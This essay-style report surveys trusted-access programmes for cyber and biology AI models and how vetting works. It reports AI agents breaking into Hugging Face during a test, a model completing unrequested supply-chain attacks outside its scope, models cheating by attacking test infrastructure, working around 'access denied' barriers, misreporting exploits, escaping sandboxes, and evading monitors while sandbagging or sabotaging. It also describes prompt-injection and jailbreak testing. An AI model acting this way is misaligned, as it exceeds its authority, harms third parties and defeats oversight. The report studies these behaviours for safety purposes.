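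Red also offers more skill at some tasks. GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, but OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and build exploits. It did better than Sol on tests of finding and documenting unknown flaws and of turning known flaws into working exploits. On a harder test involving V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Sol did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. Sol also scored higher on another test that gave credit for detailed reports as well as for finding flaws, which OpenAI believes is because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A defender who mostly needs clear reports for maintainers may be better off with Sol, the more restricted model.

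OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws itself. It found two V8 flaws that an attacker could combine, and Google fixed a high-severity flaw that OpenAI had reported. In the kernel of a popular operating system, OpenAI counted more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. It was still working with partners and maintainers to disclose and fix these when it announced the model, so the count, like Glasswing's, mostly measured flaws found rather than flaws fixed.

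OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, below Critical. It had just delayed another model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out Critical. The Next Web points out that the framework covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber have the same rating, although Sol answered 1.5% of the advanced requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. Vetting, monitoring and account security have to provide nearly all of the protection that OpenAI removed by training GPT-5.6-Cyber.

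An organisation applies for Red by filling in a form. Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI runs its own checks on whether the applicant is suitable. The organisation must also use single sign-on, which lets it control its employees' logins centrally. According to OpenAI's guide for administrators, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the lower refusal settings are off by default, and an administrator turns them on for chosen employees or projects. This is better than admitting an entire team by default, because a thief who steals a salesperson's password gets only the ordinary model.

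By November the gap between the tiers had grown. Under the rules OpenAI published that month, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on stronger or newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Red reduced refusals on all of these models. Individuals could apply only for Blue, so even an independent researcher with an excellent record had no ordinary way to get the newest models with fewer refusals. This fell short of the aim OpenAI stated in April, to serve legitimate defenders "large and small", although the company said it was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

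### Who joined

By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). The organisations included security companies, defence organisations and police forces. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve defence and police customers. OpenAI has also given access to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

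Poland's national response team, one of these vetted users, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, which makes network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. This is a rare case in which vetted access helped to close flaws that attackers were using. The Polish researchers directed the work and tested the findings themselves, so the results were not due to the models alone.

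ENISA and the EU's own response team reviewed 27 software projects using several companies' models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. This result is encouraging for AI-assisted searches that involve experts, but it cannot be credited to OpenAI's models alone.

Cost and lack of staff keep out many organisations that would pass the vetting. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, followed by local governments, smaller banks, charities and open-source maintainers. The subsidy is credit for OpenAI's own products. The company wanted customers to use the credit within six months, which is a short time for a water company that needs months to approve a new tool. OpenAI is trying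 to help through a pilot that combines access with training, which it runs with an organisation that shares security information among American public bodies.

Some defenders will use the models without joining Daybreak, through products made by OpenAI's partners. Daybreak members may not resell their access or build it into products, but OpenAI makes exceptions for selected partners such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. By September, partners had announced more than 35 products and services. Anthropic made a similar choice when it decided to put Mythos 5 inside security products. A hospital using such a product can benefit from the model without being able to prompt it freely. OpenAI then depends partly on its partner to limit what the hospital can do.

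### Google's smaller models

Google began with CodeMender, a tool that searches code for flaws, checks them and writes patches, and then built cheaper models for it. On 21 July, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a small model that Google had trained specially for this work. Governments and trusted partners would get it through CodeMender in a limited pilot.

A small model is useful here because data can take an enormous number of paths through a large program, and each path may contain a different flaw. CodeMender runs the model many times on different parts of the code and combines the results into one report. This resembles Fort's argument that a good search system can make up for a weaker model. Because CodeMender works this way, Google's results measure the model and the tool together. On one standard test, CodeMender could call the model up to five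 times before answering.

In a search of V8 with a fixed number of attempts, the new model found 55 confirmed flaws, Google's public Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The special training therefore helped the new model find eight more flaws than Google's public model, an increase of 17%. Opus 4.6 was already an old model by July. In a related test on Chrome, Google left out newer models from other companies because their safeguards made them refuse the task.

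The model is small but can still cause harm. Within two hours, one of Google's security teams used it to find serious flaws in the company's own services. The model also produced an exploit that worked every time despite two standard protections. Focusing a model on repair does not remove its dual-use capability, because checking a repair often requires an exploit.

On 2 September, Google opened the Fairwind Program with more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others depend on come first. Fairwind falls between the other two programmes because Google chooses organisations by importance, as Anthropic did for Glasswing, but has admitted several times as many.

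Applicants contact the team that manages their Google Cloud account, so applying is awkward for anyone who is not already a customer. Google investigates an organisation's security history and whether it has behaved ethically. Members may give access only to their own security staff, and may not share or sell access. They must keep track of who uses it and have phishing-resistant logins. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits some dual-use work, including malware analysis and authorised simulated attacks, for defence or academic research.

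Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with a public Gemini model instead. If the 17% difference in the V8 search is typical, many outsiders are at only a small disadvantage in finding flaws. They may be at a larger disadvantage in proving that a flaw is exploitable, which Google's comparison did not measure.

Google says that its newer system can produce patches ready for use in minutes instead of weeks. Neither announcement says what share of reported flaws were false alarms or what share of patches maintainers accepted. For a repair tool, both figures matter more than the number of flaws found. Finding 55 real flaws among 60 reports would save a maintainer a lot of time, but finding them among 600 might waste more time than it saved. A patch can also pass automatic tests and still break something that customers rely on. Google's own codebases, where it already uses CodeMender, would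 be a good source for these figures.

### What a verified identity can prove

All of these programmes are based on the assumption that people who pass a check are much less likely to misuse a model. This is plausible, because a criminal who has to show a passport gives investigators a lead, and a company can ban a known person more effectively than an anonymous account. Verification also makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts and spread an attack among them. But it does not show what users intend to do.

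Stealing an account is the simplest way around the check. Physical keys stop most phishing, but a thief can sometimes take over a session without logging in by copying the browser cookie that keeps the user logged in. The program that GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write was meant to read this kind of file.

Automated use raises a similar problem, because a program cannot touch a physical key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* explains that requiring the key for every request makes automation impractical, but requiring it less often may leave a stolen session usable. By default, OpenAI accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses approved in advance, which makes stolen credentials harder to use elsewhere.

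A dishonest employee of an approved security firm can pass every login check, and has a real name, a real employer and a good reason to ask for exploits. OpenAI's monitoring could catch an obvious attack on a third party, but much of this person's legitimate work looks like an attack. The employer is better placed to notice misuse because it knows which clients have agreed to a test. Google's requirement that members track their employees' use therefore helps, if someone reads the records.

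Misuse by insiders or through stolen accounts is harder to avoid in a larger programme. At the hypothetical 1% risk used earlier for Glasswing, about 20 of Daybreak's 2,000 organisations would let an outsider in. OpenAI should therefore plan for misuse by approved accounts instead of treating it as an exception. This risk does not make the larger programme a mistake, because it also protects many more systems and most of its members do not have the most permissive models.

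False credentials are a different weakness. A borrowed or forged document may pass an online check, and a state can supply its agents with genuine documents and a registered company. A business check can confirm that the company exists, but telling a real security firm from a front requires knowledge of its work. This is a good reason to ask for past clients or published research, as Anthropic does for its second tier, though a patient state could provide those too. Identity checks probably work best against ordinary criminals in a hurry.

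The same checks also exclude honest people, for reasons that have little to do with whether they are good defenders. Daybreak is not available in every region. Individuals need a paid plan, an acceptable identity document and a physical key, and some accounts managed by employers cannot use the required security settings.

In August, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and invited the users to reapply. It did not explain the fault, but since correcting it led to removing access, the process may have wrongly approved some people. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person says they lost access after more than a month, reapplied on the advice of support staff and were then told they were ineligible. Two others describe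 similar trouble. Nobody has verified these reports, and people who reapplied without difficulty had little reason to post.

Such users could do little about a refusal. OpenAI said at the time that it allowed no "retries or appeals" after a failed verification. By November it sometimes allowed another attempt, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. An applicant who cannot find out which criterion they failed is no better off than an organisation that Anthropic passed over for Glasswing, even though clear criteria are supposed to make central judgement unnecessary.

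OpenAI and Google have published how many organisations they admitted. Their announcements of these programmes don't say how many applicants were refused, how many accounts were closed for abuse or how many attacks were traced to verified users, so they don't directly show whether vetting works. The number of refusals alone would not show this either, because most of the people refused could be honest. If 10 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, a check that stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else would refuse nine attackers and about 500 honest people. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the one admitted attacker can do with the model before someone notices. The companies could publish the rate of confirmed abuse in each tier, and how long they took to detect it, without telling attackers how to pass the check.

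## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber: staging a model rated Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It was the first model to receive that rating. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public with its cyber abilities restricted. A small group of testers got access to the full abilities first, and in November OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work.

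### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

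Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 component. On that test, Astra took control far more often than Sol and wrote much less text. It also found and used two zero-days outside the test.

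Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which OpenAI did not name. In the browser, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of the machine. The browser attack went further than those in Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview, which left out the sandbox.

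Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, and Sol solved 34.

The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described evidence from only one browser and one operating system, which does not by itself establish that Astra met the condition. Outsiders could not easily repeat the tests, because OpenAI ran them with fewer restrictions than the public version has. Still, rating Astra too high would have done fairly little harm. If it was really only High, some defenders and customers faced unnecessary restrictions for a while, whereas rating it too low could have given attackers such a tool with weaker safeguards.

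### From pause to release

The first stage applied to OpenAI's own staff. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements listed in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) include isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model could use tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that versions of the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and that use was restricted for a period before wider internal access.

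A second pause came after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its training systems. It held back a larger training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

The public release on 3 September came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work first, then extend that access to Daybreak Blue, its verified tier for routine defence. The public and the first outside defenders therefore received the model at about the same time. Any head start for defenders had to come from the public version's refusals, as it did when Anthropic released Fable 5. GPT-6 Cyber reached its first customers on 5 November, 63 days after Astra's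 public release.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards at launch would be stricter than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly pause or stop long tasks, including tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be asked to review the suspicious step, while tasks run through OpenAI's API would stop.

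The Daybreak Blue stage gave defenders less than the September plan suggested. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra, even with Blue access, refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacking a program over a network, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Blue is not meant for this kind of work, so some refusals were intentional, but by November Blue access did not reduce refusals at all on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

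GPT-6 Cyber is available only through the stricter tier, Daybreak Red. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the early users. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

### How well Astra resists jailbreaks

Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

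That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. According to the system card, OpenAI instructed other AI models to write its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so older models were likely to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so memorising familiar tricks does not fully explain Astra's high score.

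OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that also protect the public version, so anyone attacking that version faces a second obstacle. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifiers. If the two fail on the same prompts, the classifiers add less protection than their own success rate suggests.

A real attacker can also try again. In another set of tests, attacking models held a conversation with Astra and adjusted to its answers. OpenAI gave them a fixed number of attempts and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than its predecessors in these tests too.

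OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This reverses the trusted-access approach by restricting a few suspicious users instead of giving verified users more access, so OpenAI does not have to verify everyone. However, an attacker who opens a new account would presumably start with the ordinary limits.

### What GPT-6 Cyber found

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. This is OpenAI's best-supported claim about the model, because Mozilla judged the severity itself. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the flaws, some based on patches the model proposed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* puts the number fixed at more than 60, or about three quarters.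 That is a much higher share than in Anthropic's open-source scan, where many reports went to volunteers.

Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview that spring. Some of the 81 may be in code written since then, but Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said the model found serious flaws even after several generations of frontier models had helped to harden the browser. Defenders therefore need time with each more capable model, even if they have already searched their code thoroughly with an earlier strong one.

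The larger claim comes from an automated search of the latest Linux kernel, which OpenAI ran in mid-October, before any customer had GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps. One group of AI agents selected the roughly 7% of the code that mattered for security and that ordinary users could reach. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third tried to trigger each flaw on isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724. More agents then wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine with standard protections. OpenAI grouped the exploits by the flaw they used and counted 948 distinct flaws.

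The run cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's own prices, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws with the same system. The 948 exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so they would be useful as the second step of an attack, after a stolen password or a browser flaw had let the attacker in.

OpenAI's agents sometimes described their work incorrectly. In an early run, they reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then added an automatic check that each exploit uses the right flaw. Its security researchers also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending a report. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not describe using outside firms to confirm the flaws, though it showed some of the new exploitation techniques to outside experts. Still,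 a working exploit is much better evidence than a model's assessment that code looks unsafe, and the kernel's maintainers can test it themselves.

IBTimes Australia reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Ten days after the run began, developers had patched 61 of the flaws, and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. That leaves exactly 588, so "previously unknown" probably means neither patched nor publicly discussed by then. If so, OpenAI cannot take credit for all 61 patches, because other people had apparently reported at least some of those flaws. Another 43 flaws had patches waiting to enter the main version of Linux.

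By the time OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, it had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, starting with the most serious, as the kernel's developers had suggested. Even if all 304 were among the 588 unknown flaws, OpenAI held working exploits for at least 284 flaws it had not disclosed. Sending everything at once might have overwhelmed the maintainers, a problem Glasswing had already encountered. But exploits for unpatched flaws in software that billions of people use are a valuable target for theft, so the speed of disclosure and the security of OpenAI's own systems both matter.

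The counts from October and November contradict a report in The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, that developers had patched all the Firefox and Linux flaws. The confusion may have arisen because OpenAI's system had written a proposed patch for each Linux flaw. The kernel's developers show some signs of coping. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

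Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested OpenAI's permissive models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber had almost no information about the plant but found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the relays' settings. OpenAI refined its safeguards after these tests.

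### When the model exceeds its authority

Vetting can establish that a user is probably honest, but it can't stop the model from attacking something the user never asked it to touch. Suppose a hospital hires a vetted security firm to test its network, and the firm tells a model to get in. The hospital's servers are too hard to break into, so the model breaks into one of the hospital's software suppliers instead and hides malicious code in the next update. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it trusts. The supplier never agreed to the test, and its other customers may install the same update.

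OpenAI treats this as a separate danger from misuse. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, so there was no malicious customer to refuse. Safeguards against this danger should start before public release, because the model can cause harm while the developer is still training or evaluating it.

To test whether Astra would behave the same way, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the cyber test OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Each task requires a model to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and OpenAI hid a second copy in one of two services belonging to the testing system. Attacking either service would be easier than solving the assigned task, but would be cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden services in 55.4% of runs. Astra made none, though it solved the assigned task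 in only 1.3% of runs.

Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test, but much more dangerous in one run by Britain's AISI. AISI put a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assigned scope without being asked, The Next Web reported on 28 September. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

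Both tests ran without safeguards, so the difference in results more likely comes from the kind of forbidden action each one measured. OpenAI's test gave Astra a way to cheat by attacking the testing system itself, and OpenAI had trained it against cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. AISI measured attacks on other targets, which a model might still treat as a legitimate way to reach its goal even if it had learned not to attack the system that scores it.

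The two tests also differed in that OpenAI counted substantial attacks whether or not they succeeded, while AISI counted only completed ones. A less skilled model's failed supply-chain attack would not appear in AISI's percentage, so some of the difference between Sol and Astra may come from Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to leave its scope. Completed attacks still matter most to the potential victim. OpenAI may also have improved Astra's behaviour after AISI tested the earlier version.

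Neither percentage predicts how often Astra would do this in normal use, where monitoring could stop it. But AISI's result is strong evidence that OpenAI's zero is not a general guarantee. OpenAI had made the same point in a 9 September revision to its system card, noting that its test used only two planted services and provided little evidence about other tasks. OpenAI also found failures in other tests. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message in ordinary office work, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

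GPT-6 Cyber also scored well on OpenAI's version of the test. It attacked services outside its scope in 0.07% of runs (about seven in 10,000), compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none when OpenAI added its usual safety instructions. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber with a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the test was more familiar to GPT-6 Cyber than to Astra, and the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in new situations.

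Trusted access can increase the risk from a model's own actions, because vetted users get the versions that refuse least and have the best reasons to assign them long, difficult attacks. An outsider can also exploit a trusted user's access, possibly without the user knowing, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 such attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for Sol.

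OpenAI's main defence after training is a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops work that appears unauthorised. The monitor covers all public use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, but the monitor is meant for cases where training has failed to prevent such behaviour.

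Customers can use technical limits that do not depend on the model's intentions. They can give the model passwords only for the systems it is testing, block network access to everything else, and require a person to approve risky steps. OpenAI recommends running GPT-6 Cyber in a sandbox, reviewing its actions, and having people oversee high-risk work. But isolation can fail against a model this good at finding flaws. In OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the computers hosting them.

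## Early access to biological capabilities

Early access to a cyber model helps defenders because they can often patch a flaw within weeks. Medical defences take much longer to develop. In the United States, a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average from the discovery of its biological target to approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Vaccines can be quicker in an emergency, but the first Covid-19 vaccines still took about 11 months, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Attackers would also need longer to build a biological weapon than to write an exploit, but if a defence takes years, a 63-day head start does very little to shorten the time people are exposed.

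People will always be susceptible to some infections and toxins, so instructions for exploiting that susceptibility may never become safe to publish. The closest equivalent to a software patch is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. Getting suppliers worldwide to do this could take years, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

Anthropic adds that a virus could spread far beyond the attacker's target. It also warns that cheaper DNA, standardised kits and common laboratory equipment have lowered practical barriers that used to protect people.

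Biological access programmes therefore have a more modest aim than Glasswing. Most let legitimate scientists work without the broad refusals that other users get. Rosalind Biodefense, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, comes closest to providing a head start. OpenAI gives governments and vetted developers free access to a biology model to work on early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. This could improve preparedness for natural outbreaks as well as attacks, but much of the benefit will take longer to arrive than a software patch.

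### OpenAI's life-science programmes

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme gives selected institutions a less restricted service. In April 2026, OpenAI also launched GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research, for qualified companies in the United States. Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers. Eligible organisations elsewhere could apply from 11 September.

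Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good safety oversight, and limit access to approved people on secure systems. In *Request access*, the application form for the preview, OpenAI asked for a named person responsible for safety, controls against misuse by insiders, and prompt removal of access from people who no longer needed it. Whoever submitted the form also had to show a government identity document.

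GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* gives the terms of both. A separate programme covers biology research with OpenAI's ordinary models.

| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's ordinary models | Rosalind 5.5 with its own safeguards | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for some members |
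| Purpose | Approved biology work, including drug and vaccine development | Reviewing literature, analysing data, planning experiments | Frontier biological research |
| What approval leaves out | GPT-Rosalind | Both Research models | Automatic access to GPT-6 Rosalind Research |

OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research members have access to more capable models. Research members go through an additional review, so OpenAI is presumably using closer monitoring to make up for less vetting in Discovery.

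Independent biologists can't use any of these routes, whereas independent security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue. A university laboratory in the United States can apply through its lead scientist, but approval covers only that laboratory. Members of both Rosalind tiers may use the models only for internal work. A drug company, for example, can plan its own experiments with GPT-Rosalind but can't build the model into a product for outside customers. Some of OpenAI's security partners can do this with its cyber models.

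The contract for ordinary models in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* makes the institution responsible for its staff. The institution must have a way to report misconduct, name someone to watch for insider threats, and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone uses the institution's login details in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the institution may have to cover OpenAI's costs, which gives it a financial reason to supervise its researchers.

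At launch, GPT-Rosalind outperformed GPT-5.4, a public OpenAI model, on 6 of 11 tasks in a test of biology research skills, so people without access to GPT-Rosalind lost little by using the public model for the other five. Its best result came from a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, which used unpublished RNA sequences to rule out memorised answers. On a prediction task, the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of past scores by human experts. This ranking somewhat overstates the model's performance because it counts only the best submission.

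### Biology and chemistry on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the rerouting also applied to chemistry, and that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of it.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that useful and dangerous research can look very similar. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, but did not yet have a classifier that could separate such requests from ordinary biology. Waiting for one would have delayed the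 whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad block.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the block. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the rules for what to allow and block, then retrained the classifier on examples based on them. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then redirected about 85% fewer biology requests, so the original block had mostly caught requests that Anthropic later decided to allow.

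The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors, who could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Sending these questions to Opus is safer only if Opus is less capable or has strong safeguards. Anthropic reported that on a later protein-design test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. As the fallback models improve, safety depends more on their safeguards.

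### The vetted route at Anthropic

By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first scientists in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it set up with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the programme as a way for professionals to use Mythos 5.1, the same model as the public Fable 5.1, for research and development. Anthropic relaxes only the biology safeguards for members and keeps those against cyberattacks in place. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to its successor, Mythos 5.2.

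The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's temporary exception to the 30-day data retention rule for Mythos 5.2 is for customers in the cyber programme. A drug company may have good reasons to keep data about its unpublished molecules off another company's servers, so the rule could discourage some honest applicants.

Anthropic's own results suggest that members gain a lot. The company gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein-design software and asked it to design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical. Turning the designs into safe and effective drugs would still take most of the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug.

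### Rules for biological design tools

Specialised AI tools that design new proteins or other molecules need access rules, as chatbots do. A refusal classifier that screens a user's questions is of little use when the user enters only a sequence.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes borrowing a method from banks, which check who is opening an account and then watch for suspicious payments. In the proposal's three tiers, research institutions vouch for their scientists, software screens the AI tool's output for dangerous designs, and the provider looks for suspicious patterns of use. Identity checks alone would miss a scientist whose work gradually became dangerous, while anonymous monitoring could detect the change but not identify the scientist. Institutions already vet staff and review the safety of experiments, so the scheme would need little new bureaucracy.

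Letting institutions vouch for their scientists would differ from the companies' current programmes mainly by relying more on the institution. OpenAI also makes institutions supervise their users, but it reviews every application itself. Accepting an institution's endorsement instead would be faster, and it could help scientists whom an AI company has never heard of. However, a university with weak oversight could admit dangerous users, and a state laboratory could vouch for scientists working on weapons under its orders.

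Managed access can also vary by tool. A provider might let anyone predict the shape of a known protein but allow only a few approved laboratories to use a tool that could redesign a virus. This avoids treating all of biology as equally dangerous. The main difficulty is that many design tools have open weights, so nobody can restrict the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic's protein experiment shows that a general model can operate such tools very well, so restricting the general model may be the only practical way to limit what less skilled users do with them.

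### The laboratory trial

A randomised trial published in February 2026 provides the best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Its 153 participants attempted a series of biology tasks, either with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages are four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not show that AI was useless.

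The study shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten failed with or without them. This is good evidence against the strongest claims made about those models. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, and no evidence about trained scientists.

A larger trial could answer the question better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. By the time researchers had recruited, trained and tested that many people, developers would probably have released stronger models.

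MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 and several other models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company's tests for its next risk level assess whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The review urges Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more tests with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments.

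### Blocked scientists and the case for caution

In September, Anthropic reported that it had banned several working scientists whose use of Claude could have helped develop biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five case studies, including research on bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and venom toxins. Users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity.

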